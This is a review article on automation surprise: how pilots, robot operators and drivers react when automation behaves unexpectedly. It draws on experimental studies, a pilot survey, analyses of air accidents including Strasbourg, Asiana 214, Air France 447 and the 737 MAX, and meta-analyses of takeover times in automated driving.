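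Once surprised, an operator tries to make sense of what she has seen. She can decide that she misread the evidence and keep her frame (her current understanding of the situation), add a detail to the frame that accounts for the evidence, or replace the frame. Replacing it, or "reframing", is slow, and people tend to avoid it, perhaps because it takes deliberate effort. Stress makes reframing harder by drawing attention to whatever stands out in the surroundings and taking up working memory. An operator who abandons the old frame without finding a new one may be even worse off, because the readings no longer fit together and she can only react to them one at a time.

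In an article by Montague, Landman says she doubts that a flinch has ever caused an aircraft to crash. She thinks the greater danger comes afterwards, when a highly stressed pilot has to resolve the mismatch between what they see and what they expect.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested how much mental capacity startle and surprise take up. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a motion simulator, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots listened to a string of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each scenario, they filled in questionnaires that scored their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

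Pilots clicked 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle. Surprise had no significant effect after Chen and colleagues adjusted for startle and for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Neither startle nor surprise significantly affected accuracy. What was happening in the flight seemed to matter more, since pilots clicked 257 milliseconds slower after an engine failure than during a normal take-off, even after similar adjustment.

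This is some evidence against the idea that surprise uses up mental capacity, but it is not a strong test of reframing. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much reframing. They also measured how fast the pilots did a side task in the 28 seconds after each event, not how long the pilots took to find the right explanation.

### The robot that turned for home

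In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) gave operators a problem they could solve from information on their screens. The 13 participants worked at a French aerospace institute and all had experience of operating robots. Each sat in a closed room and supervised a ground robot outdoors through its camera. In automatic mode, the robot found its own way. An operator who moved the joystick had control until she let go of it.

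The mission took about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and looked for a target, and the operator then steered it by hand to compare the short messages on the target's two sides. While she was doing this, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, and the robot set off for base. The battery icon turned orange with a warning below it, the mode display flashed twice as it changed to automatic, and the mission display changed to "Back to Base". The participants should have recognised these signs, because they had practised dealing with a low battery in training and knew to let the robot go.

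Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept taking back control to finish reading the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes in the 50 seconds they had. The other four quickly noticed the problem and let the robot drive home.

Eye-tracking data supported these accounts. None of the nine looked at the battery icon during the conflict, but all four of the others did. The nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the video and looked at about three areas of the display, while the four who let the robot go spent 82% of theirs on the video and looked at nearly eight areas. Heart rates averaged 17 beats a minute above resting for the nine, compared with three for the four.

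The sample of thirteen people was very small, and Dehais and colleagues accept that some of the persistence may have occurred by chance. They ran no significance tests on the group of four. Comparing the two groups is also partly misleading because the nine were still driving, which requires watching the video and probably raises the heart rate by itself, while the four had stopped. It is fairer to compare the nine with themselves just before the robot turned for home, when they were also driving. Their heart rates rose further during the conflict, and they looked at fewer areas. But the study had no comparison group in which the robot's battery stayed charged, so the same changes might have occurred in any operator who was about to finish the job. The study also used only one kind of conflict.

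The robot's design probably helped the false belief persist. Whenever an operator moved the joystick, the robot responded, just as the drifting car responds to a nudge of the wheel. The robot's behavior contradicted the belief again only when the operator let go.

### A careless operator or a breakdown in teamwork?

One account of automation surprise places the fault with the operator, who has come to trust the system too much and so monitors it poorly, misses things on the screen, and loses track of what the system is doing. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, attribute this account to Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency.

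The rival account treats the operator and the automation as a team, and a surprise as a breakdown in their coordination. In such a breakdown, the automation acts without an immediate command, the displays give little indication of what it will do next, and the operator's mental model has gaps. De Boer and Dekker take their version from *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, in which Rankin, Woltjer and Field concentrate on how pilots reframe the situation and call for more attention to what helps or obstructs them. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, supports this account with an accident for which no training, written guidance or likely experience could have prepared the people involved. Careless monitoring would be a poor explanation for such a surprise.

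To compare the accounts, de Boer and Dekker surveyed 200 airline pilots, whom they consider representative of Dutch commercial pilots. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours. Asked to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 reported an event. In 90% of cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one event damaged an aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot has about three automation surprises a year. A pilot can expect one serious enough to report about once every three years.

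| | Individual account | Team account | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the surprise | May fall considerably | Need not fall | No change in 59%, a marked fall in 9% |
| Who discovers the problem | An alert or a colleague | Often the pilot herself | The pilot 89%, an alert 7%, a colleague 5% |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Gaps in knowledge of the automation | System malfunction 63%, wrong input 24%, lack of knowledge 19%, too much trust 12%, poor awareness 8% |

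De Boer and Dekker conclude that the team account fits on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Even they read the individual account as implying only that a single surprise *may* reduce trust considerably. A survey can also count only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, so pilots are likely to appear to have discovered most of them. No respondent said that air traffic control had noticed first, but in the American incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed, controllers were the first to notice most of the course deviations.

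The figures on causes need the most caution. The most common answer was a malfunction, which, taken literally, fits neither account. De Boer and Dekker interpret it as a sign that pilots had misunderstood a system that was working properly, since real malfunctions are rare in aviation. This is plausible, but their only evidence was the pilots' descriptions. The percentages also don't all have the same base. Pilots mentioned too much trust in 38 cases, which is 12% of the 315 reasons they gave but 21% of the 180 events. Counted by event, too much trust may be about as common as lack of knowledge.

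Complacency is also hard to report in oneself, because a pilot who wasn't checking the displays may not realize it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that their results rest on self-reports from volunteers, and they raise dissonance as a possible explanation for some of them. A surprise may threaten a pilot's self-esteem, and she may restore it by remembering that she solved the problem herself. They consider this explanation slightly far-fetched. The survey is good evidence that most surprises are harmless, but it can't show why they happen. The two accounts also overlap, since a poor display can cause gaps in a pilot's knowledge or poor monitoring.

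### Dissonance, narrowed attention or too much to do?

Dehais and colleagues considered several reasons why nine of their operators persisted. They cite Festinger and others for the idea that the more people commit to a goal, the harder they find it to drop, and reading the target was crucial to the mission. But they prefer the simpler explanation that the conflict caused stress, which narrowed the operators' attention to the video. They doubt that a heavier visual workload was responsible, because the driving was no more visually demanding after the robot turned for home than before.

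Their results fit narrowed attention better than dissonance. A person has to take evidence in before defending a belief against it. The nine operators knew that the robot kept leaving, and they may well have found that uncomfortable. But they never looked at the icon that showed why, so they can't have been explaining that information away. If they avoided the icon because they did not want to know, they must already have suspected what it would show. Afterwards, they said that they had missed the alerts and had not understood the robot, which people still defending a belief would be unlikely to say.

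Narrowed attention is harder to separate from high workload in general, because both leave the operator without the information she needs. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, startle and the work of controlling a failing aircraft each slowed the pilots. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) associate good performance with frequent movement between levels of control, from handling the aircraft to pursuing longer-term goals. An operator can't do this if her attention has narrowed or if she is too busy.

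When an operator has only seconds to respond, narrowed attention and workload explain her persistence better than dissonance does. They also don't depend on dissonance theory, whose main prediction failed in the 2024 replication. Dissonance is more plausible when she has seen the evidence, has time to think about it and would be embarrassed to be wrong. A car owner who has told his friends that his car drives itself might find a new excuse every time it brakes for no reason. But if the car has worked well for a year, he may just be reasoning from experience.

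Experiments could do more to distinguish dissonance from narrowed attention. If an eye tracker shows that the operator never looked at the contradictory evidence, dissonance is unlikely. If she looked at it and called it a glitch, she may have been explaining it away. But people sometimes look at a display without taking it in, so researchers would also have to ask her what she saw. Researchers could also let half the participants choose a plan and announce it, and assign the same plan to the rest, with identical displays and workload. Dissonance theory predicts that those who chose the plan would stick to it longer, whereas narrowed attention gives no reason to expect a difference. Measuring heart rate wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because it rises with effort and fear as well as discomfort.

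Dehais and colleagues also propose briefly removing the information that a persisting operator is staring at and showing her an explicit visual message instead. They report that this kind of intervention has worked with pilots. Narrowed attention could explain why it works, but the message may also give the operator the explanation she was missing. Blanking the video without any message would be a better test of the attention explanation, since it would free her attention without giving her a new reason to change her mind.

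## What role did the mismatch play in aircraft accidents?

Accident investigators infer what the pilots believed from flight recorders and wreckage, and they can't rerun the flight to see whether a crew that knew more would have avoided the accident. Because they know how the flight ended, a missed warning can look more obvious to them than it was at the time. Accidents are also an unusual sample, since most automation surprises do no harm. In two of the six accidents below, at Strasbourg and San Francisco, the crews apparently noticed nothing until it was too late. In the other four, they knew that something was wrong but did not work out what it was or how to stop it.

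### Strasbourg: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The approach beacon gave the pilots direction and distance but no vertical guidance, so they had to set the descent themselves. While briefing the approach, the captain had worked out from the chart that he needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft began its descent at the right place, but it descended at 3,300 feet a minute, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). It hit a mountain 58 seconds after the descent began, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

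On an A320, pilots set the descent on a panel below the windscreen. A button switches the autopilot between two pairs of modes: heading and vertical speed, or track over the ground and flight path angle. Pilots set the vertical speed or the angle with the same knob and read it in the same window. The window shows an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3". On this aircraft, it showed a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "33", without the last two zeros. The numerals are about three times as large as the letters that indicate the mode.

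The rate of descent that corresponds to an angle depends on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground. At 150 knots (nautical miles an hour, with 6,076 feet to the nautical mile), the calculation is:

150 × 6,076 ÷ 60 ≈ 15,190 feet travelled over the ground each minute

15,190 × tan 3.3° ≈ 15,190 × 0.0577 ≈ 880 feet of descent each minute

The commission of investigation put the intended descent rate at about 800 feet a minute, which corresponds to a ground speed of just under 140 knots. The aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as it should have been. At 150 knots, that is a slope of about 12 degrees.

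Fire had ruined the main flight data recorder, and no recorder stored what the pilots had selected on the panel. The commission concluded from a second recorder and simulations that the autopilot was almost certainly in the heading and vertical speed modes throughout the descent. Accounts of the accident often say that the captain set 3.3 degrees in the wrong mode, but the commission could not establish why the autopilot was in those modes and was left with three hypotheses.

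| What may have happened | What the captain would have believed | The commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| He forgot to change modes, or pressed a similar button that changes the units of altitude | The autopilot was in angle mode | Quite probable |
| He knew it was in vertical speed mode, but dialled in the number from his briefing | He had set the right number | Quite probable |
| The mode button failed, or the autopilot received a different value from the one on the panel | The autopilot would fly what he had set | Unlikely |

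The match between the numbers is the best evidence that the crew meant an angle. The commission also considered whether the captain had spun the knob too far in a hurry, intending to correct it later. This was physically possible, since one full turn in vertical speed mode adds 3,200 feet a minute, but it would have been quite a coincidence for a careless turn to stop at exactly the two digits he had briefed.

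Under all three hypotheses, the crew had an expectation mismatch and did not notice it, so that conclusion is much more certain than any particular account of how the mismatch arose. Several signs could have alerted them. The vertical speed passed 1,000 feet a minute 44 seconds before impact. A few seconds later, the needle should have reached the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet a minute, and turned amber, while the nose was more than five degrees below the horizon. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the aircraft was getting too fast and extended the airbrakes. He treated the speed as a problem in itself and apparently never asked what was causing it. Twelve seconds later, he said they would have to watch that it didn't descend. The aircraft was then about 500 feet too low, and the co-pilot was already talking about the runway's approach line.

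Both pilots were busy getting the aircraft onto that line. They had planned a different approach from the one the controller expected, changed their minds late, and then accepted radar guidance that did not bring them onto the line in time. While correcting this, they also had to lower the flaps and the landing gear. Neither pilot called out the height checks that the procedure required at nine and seven miles from the beacon. The flight director, which shows how far the aircraft is from its selected path, gave a reassuring reading. Its bars were centred because the aircraft was doing what the autopilot had been set to do.

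The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and his co-pilot had 61. The captain was wary of the aircraft. Seven weeks earlier, he had been flying another A320 when it unexpectedly increased its rate of descent to 5,000 feet a minute, and he had overridden the autopilot. He was still talking about this with a colleague on the day of the accident. According to the commission, a pilot can be wary of an aircraft in general but have complete confidence in one of its simpler functions, especially one that resembles the equipment he used before.

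The commission criticised the layout of the controls but said it could not demonstrate that the layout had caused this crew's error. It found that crews often confused the two modes in training. Reported incidents suggested that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, a crew in service confused them and did not notice for some time. That rate would imply about 14 such errors in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992, and the commission thought that reports tended to understate the true frequency. It also found at least two earlier incidents much like this one, in different countries, that neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had heard about. One airline had already forbidden its crews to use the angle mode.

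The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not yet require. This system sounds an alarm when the ground is getting close too quickly, even if the crew suspects nothing, so it might have ended the mismatch regardless of the cause.

### San Francisco: an autothrottle in "hold"

When Asiana Airlines flight 214 approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013, the weather was clear enough for the pilots to see the runway. The radio guidance normally used for the descent was out of service, and the Boeing 777 was too high. The pilot at the controls tried to descend faster and, in doing so, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control.

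The autothrottle on a 777 moves the thrust levers, but it holds a selected speed only in some modes. The sequence below combines the account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* with the fuller list of modes in *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the accident.

| What the pilot did | Autothrottle mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flew the approach with the autopilot on | Speed (SPD) | The autothrottle controlled the airspeed |
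| Selected "flight level change", intending to descend faster | Thrust (THR) | The aircraft began to climb towards the selected altitude of 3,000 feet |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | Hold (HOLD) | The levers stayed at idle, and the autothrottle no longer controlled the airspeed |

The first surprise was that the aircraft began to climb. The crew had already set an altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below 2,000 feet, so "change level" made it climb. The pilot noticed and stopped the climb, but his correction caused a second mode change, from thrust to hold, which none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. Nobody had asked for "hold", so this was an indirect mode change of the kind that Leveson's group had listed 16 years earlier.

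The crew then nearly restored the autothrottle's speed control by accident. NTSB staff explained that the autothrottle returns to speed mode if the autopilot and both flight directors are off. The pilot flying called for "flight director off", and the crew switched off both flight directors, but the two were never off at the same time. Pilots sometimes switched them off and on again, an informal habit that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention. If both had been off at once, the aircraft would probably have begun protecting its speed again, and the crew might never have known that it had stopped.

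At 500 feet, the aircraft descended through the correct glidepath at 1,200 feet a minute with its engines at idle. Crews are supposed to abandon the landing if the approach isn't stable by that height. Nobody made the 500-foot call. At 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, the monitoring pilot said "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward for a go-around. At 1,200 feet a minute, the descent from 500 feet to 90 takes about 20 seconds, so the crew had some time to notice the problem but hardly any to recover afterwards. The aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

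The pilot flying had more than 9,000 hours but only 43 on the 777, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). Asiana argued, according to GBH (2014), that the crew reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even in hold. This argument has some merit, because the autothrottle controls the speed in most situations a pilot meets, so a pilot would learn that rule before its exception.

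The mismatch only partly explains the accident. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB identified the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and a late go-around. It listed the autothrottle's complexity and inadequate documentation as contributing factors. The crew could have seen that the airspeed was falling without understanding any of the modes. Their belief about the autothrottle explains why they may have felt no need to look, but checking the speed during a landing is a basic duty because such beliefs can be wrong.

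### Nagoya: pushing against the trim

At Nagoya, the crew knew the name of the mode they were in. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was landing by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever. The lever selects go-around mode, which adds thrust and commands a climb to abandon the landing. The captain told him at once that he had triggered the lever and should disengage it, then warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The first officer pushed the nose down to get back to the glidepath. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, both autopilots came on.

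Two types of surface at an airliner's tail control whether its nose points up or down. The elevators are hinged flaps that respond to the pilot's control column. They are attached to the much larger horizontal stabiliser, which tilts slowly to trim the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. The two normally work together, but here the first officer was moving the elevators nose-down while the autopilot, still commanding a climb, tilted the stabiliser nose-up. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a summary by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the stabiliser's movement as compensation for the pilot's push on the column. Pushing harder to descend therefore moved the aircraft further from its normal trim.

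The times and angles come from the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer triggers the go lever |
| 87 | Both autopilots come on |
| 87 to 69 | The stabiliser moves from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
| About 57 | The autopilots are off again |
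| 43 | At about 510 feet, the captain says that he is taking over |
| 34 | The thrust levers move well forward, and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 14 | It reaches about 1,730 feet, and the nose drops |

The steep climb began 23 seconds after the autopilots went off. During that time the automation was no longer resisting the pilots, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. The aircraft could still descend towards the runway, and looked almost normal, only because the elevators were pushed nose-down. This balance was precarious because the elevators were already near their nose-down limit when the captain took the controls. Adding thrust tends to raise the nose, since the engines hang below the wings, and he had little elevator left to oppose it. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and 264 of the 271 people on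 board died.

It is harder to establish what the crew expected from the autopilots, because the voice recording has no clear statement of why they switched them on. They may have hoped that the autopilots would bring the aircraft back to the glidepath. If so, they misjudged what go-around mode did once an autopilot was flying it, which would count as mode confusion even though the captain had named the mode correctly. They also seem not to have realised how far the stabiliser had moved. The cockpit had an indicator for its position, and the force needed on the control column was another clue, but a pilot already pushing the nose down might well think that force was just part of getting back to the glidepath.

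The two pilots also worked together badly. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission noted that the captain left the first officer in charge of flying but gave him so many instructions that the first officer lost the initiative. The captain also failed to make the calls expected of a monitoring pilot when the aircraft was too high and too slow. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators blamed the design of the flight control computers as well as pilot error and training. All three seem necessary to explain the accident. A competent crew could have disconnected the autopilots and retrimmed the aircraft, but the design made the instinctive response of pushing on the column part of the problem, because at low altitude this neither disconnected the autopilot nor stopped the trim.

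### Air France 447: a stall warning that came and went

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings disagreed, so the Airbus A330's autopilot disconnected. The captain was out of the cockpit, and the two co-pilots had to take over. Unlike the crews at Strasbourg and San Francisco, they knew immediately that they had lost some of their automation.

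The aircraft had also switched to "alternate law", a set of rules for its flight controls with fewer protections than usual. The computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft even if he pulls the sidestick all the way back, but under alternate law he can stall it.

The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed. When the stall warning sounded, he selected full thrust and kept the nose up, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, a summary of the investigation. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was fully stalled. It reached about 38,000 feet and then fell with its nose still high. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, and the crew never did this for long enough.

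The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, which should have been enough to identify the problem, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The system treated readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and it could not give a stall warning without them. When the nose came down and the measured speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot could therefore set off the warning by correctly pushing forward and silence it by pulling back.

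This pattern could mislead someone, but it can't explain how the accident began, because the aircraft was already stalled when the warning first stopped, and the warning had been correct until then. At most, it helps explain why the crew did not recover, including after the captain returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. He entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped, so he had little chance to hear it working correctly.

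The pilot flying may have acted on the false belief that the normal protections were still working. Full thrust with the stick back is a reasonable response to an imminent stall on an Airbus when those protections are there to prevent it. But his actions can also be explained without that belief, since a startled pilot with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude might do the same to stop the aircraft descending.

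The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, puts considerable weight on the crew's actions. Its list of causes includes the blocked probes, control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had shortcomings and that the airline had begun to replace them two days before the accident. The European regulator had decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

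The original fault had partly cleared by the time the crew most needed help. The captain's speed display and the standby instrument differed for less than a minute, while the aircraft took about four and a half minutes to go from cruising flight to the ocean, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. All 228 people on board died. A real failure had surprised the pilots, but for most of that time they failed to understand the stall, which had nothing to do with the autopilot.

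### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manuals

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in rare conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If the wing's angle to the airflow appeared dangerously high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down. It took that angle from a single sensor. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally, and do it again after the pilot had corrected it.

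This happened to Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018, soon after it took off from Jakarta. According to AirInsight, the captain repeatedly countered MCAS with nose-up commands while the first officer tried to find out what was wrong. The manuals could not help him because they did not describe MCAS. The first officer took control seconds before the final dive. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), killing all 189 people on board.

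Each of the captain's corrections temporarily removed the effect of the fault, which probably made the fault harder to understand. The pilots were also dealing with several warnings at once. An indicator that should have helped them identify the sensor error did not work as intended because of a mistake during the aircraft's development. Indonesia's accident investigators told victims' families that the missing guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond properly (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

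When Boeing assessed the dangers of MCAS, it assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, according to ThePrint. The day before the accident, another crew dealt with the same fault in the same 737 MAX and landed safely.

| | First response | Time to recognise the problem and stop MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Within 3 seconds of recognising the failure | No separate figure |
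| The previous day's crew | About 8 seconds | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Lion Air 610 | About 8 seconds | Never |

NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives the eight-second figure for both crews. That is more than twice the assumed three seconds, but the last column is much more important. A pilot who feels the nose drop can pull it up without knowing why it dropped, which would be enough if the malfunction happened only once. But MCAS kept activating, so someone also had to work out that the automatic trim was responsible and switch it off. The crew that managed this took 55 times the assumed four seconds.

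Boeing had not examined repeated false activations of MCAS, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The three-second figure was in line with the American regulator's guidance, so the error was not Boeing's alone. But it had consequences for the rest of the assessment. As the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) explains, Boeing rated MCAS malfunctions below the level of severity that would have required a more rigorous analysis. If pilots can be relied on to deal with a failure in seconds, the failure looks minor, and there is less reason to check whether they really can. (Regulators later changed how they certify aircraft.)

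Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. An erroneous sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the stabiliser was hard to turn back by hand. They later restored the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. Knowing about MCAS had evidently brought them closer to the right response, but it wasn't enough. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about flying, says that Boeing expected crews to treat an MCAS failure like any other trim problem, and that this was a bad assumption in both accidents.

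### How much does the mismatch explain?

One way to judge the role of the mismatch is to ask whether telling each crew, in a sentence, what their aircraft was doing would have changed the outcome. The answer varies a good deal between flights.

| Accident | Did the crew notice a problem? | What they apparently did not understand | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | No | They were descending at 3,300 feet a minute | 58 seconds from the start of the descent to impact |
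| Asiana 214 | Only at 90 feet | The autothrottle was not controlling the speed | About 20 seconds from 500 feet to the first call |
| Nagoya | Yes | The stabiliser was almost fully nose-up | 100 seconds from the go lever to impact |
| Air France 447 | Yes | The aircraft was stalled | About 4½ minutes from cruise to impact |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes | MCAS was moving the stabiliser | Most of a 13-minute flight |

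At Strasbourg, telling the pilots early enough that they were descending at 3,300 feet a minute would almost certainly have saved the aircraft, because it was working and they knew how to stop a descent. Strasbourg is the clearest case of an unnoticed mismatch, whichever of the commission's hypotheses is right. The mismatch on Asiana 214 also went unnoticed, and telling the pilots that the autothrottle wasn't holding their speed would probably have prevented the accident. But a glance at the airspeed would probably have been enough too, and the approach had been going badly before the mode changed, so poor flying and monitoring explain the accident at least as much as the mismatch does.

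The Nagoya accident falls between a mismatch the crew did not notice and a surprise they could not explain. They knew the aircraft was in go-around mode but apparently did not understand the consequences, so telling them the mode again would not have helped. They needed to be told about the stabiliser and to know how to retrim it.

The crews of Air France 447 and Lion Air 610 were both surprised without an explanation, but the causes differed. On Air France 447, the automation had handed over control and the pilots had to fly the aircraft. A correct stall warning had been sounding for most of a minute, so more information about the autopilot is unlikely to have helped, and handling skill is probably the better explanation. On Lion Air 610, the pilots were right to expect the aircraft to keep its nose up in normal flight, but a sensor and a function that depended on it were wrong. In Wen's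 terms, most of the difference between operator and machine came from the machine, so describing the accident mainly as a flaw in the crew's mental model would be misleading.

All of these accidents can be explained without cognitive dissonance. The Strasbourg captain seems to have failed to take in the vertical speed, rather than noticing it and finding a reason to discount it. The Air France pilots may have heard the stall warning and refused to believe it, which would be closer to dissonance. But they may equally have been too overloaded to process it, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings.

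In this small group, the crews that noticed a problem also had the most time, but it did not save them because they spent it fighting the symptoms. The Lion Air crew that flew the day before the crash did the same for more than three minutes, then cut off the trim. Their manuals had no more information about MCAS than those of the crew that died. Fortune (2018) quotes Roger Cox, a retired American investigator, asking why one crew could cope and the next could not. Whatever the full answer, the surviving crew did not need to know that MCAS existed, only to suspect the trim and have a switch that stopped it.

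## How long does a driver need to take over control?

The airline crews had between about 20 seconds and several minutes to respond, but a driver often has only a few seconds. In experiments, the average takeover time is between two and three seconds. In most of these experiments, researchers used a simulator and measured the time from the car's takeover request until the driver first pressed a pedal, turned the wheel or pushed a button.

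### When the clock starts and stops

When the automation fails silently, without a takeover request to alert the driver, takeover time includes the time she needs to notice the problem.

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two main conventions. Some researchers measure to the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand back on the wheel. Others measure to the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second convention because getting the hands back on the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in very different situations. But even a deliberate input shows only that the driver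 has started to control the car, and she may still not know what is in the next lane.

In a simulator experiment by Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, drivers either watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages. The car then gave them five seconds' warning to take over by pressing a button. The type of task affected their pupils and eye movements before the warning but made no significant difference to how fast they pressed the button. Pressing a button doesn't require any understanding of the road, so this result does not show that both tasks left drivers equally ready to drive. The eye-movement effects were very small, and the researchers had usable data from only 27 of their 42 participants.

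### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles the largest set of takeover times, with 520 averages from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the highest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Drivers received a takeover request in all but 34 of the 520 averages, so the mean mostly describes announced handovers.

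Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what makes drivers take over faster or slower. Each of the last two rows of the table is based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
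| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |

Drivers who are given more time to take over tend to take longer, because they use some of the extra time to check their mirrors or settle into a better position. In one experiment at 110 km/h that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with a budget of 4 seconds took over after 2.28 seconds on average, and those with 8 seconds took 2.80. The second group still had 5.2 seconds left, compared with 1.7 for the first. A short takeover time may therefore just mean that the driver was in an emergency.

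Handheld devices are a simpler problem. The driver has to put the phone down and return her hands to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cars should not allow handheld tasks if an urgent takeover is possible.

The practice effect also means that published average takeover times are probably too short. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. A car owner facing her first failure may take about a second longer to respond than she would the next time.

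Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate each factor while holding the others constant. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the factors multiply. The model gives 2.15 seconds for an urgent handover in a Level 3 car with an audible request, when the driver is looking at a fixed screen and no other road users are in the way. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to take other road users into account multiplies it by 1.20:

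2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

The effect of traffic is less certain than the others. *A systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links higher traffic volumes to shorter takeover times. Heavy traffic may sometimes make a situation more urgent and sometimes give the driver more to check. The evidence on age is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, even though some of their studies compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70.

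Zhang's collection includes some Level 2 studies, in which drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. A second meta-analysis, Weaver and DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020), covers only Level 3. Shi and Bengler (2022) explain that it examines how the time budget, other tasks and the information given to the driver affect takeover performance, which includes how well the driver takes over as well as how quickly. Liang and colleagues cite both meta-analyses as evidence that the time budget influences takeover time and the outcome.

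### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in Zhang's figures describes how much the averages differ from one another, and each average already combines fast and slow drivers. The figures therefore don't show that most drivers need between one and four seconds. Individual takeover times are also skewed, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take very long.

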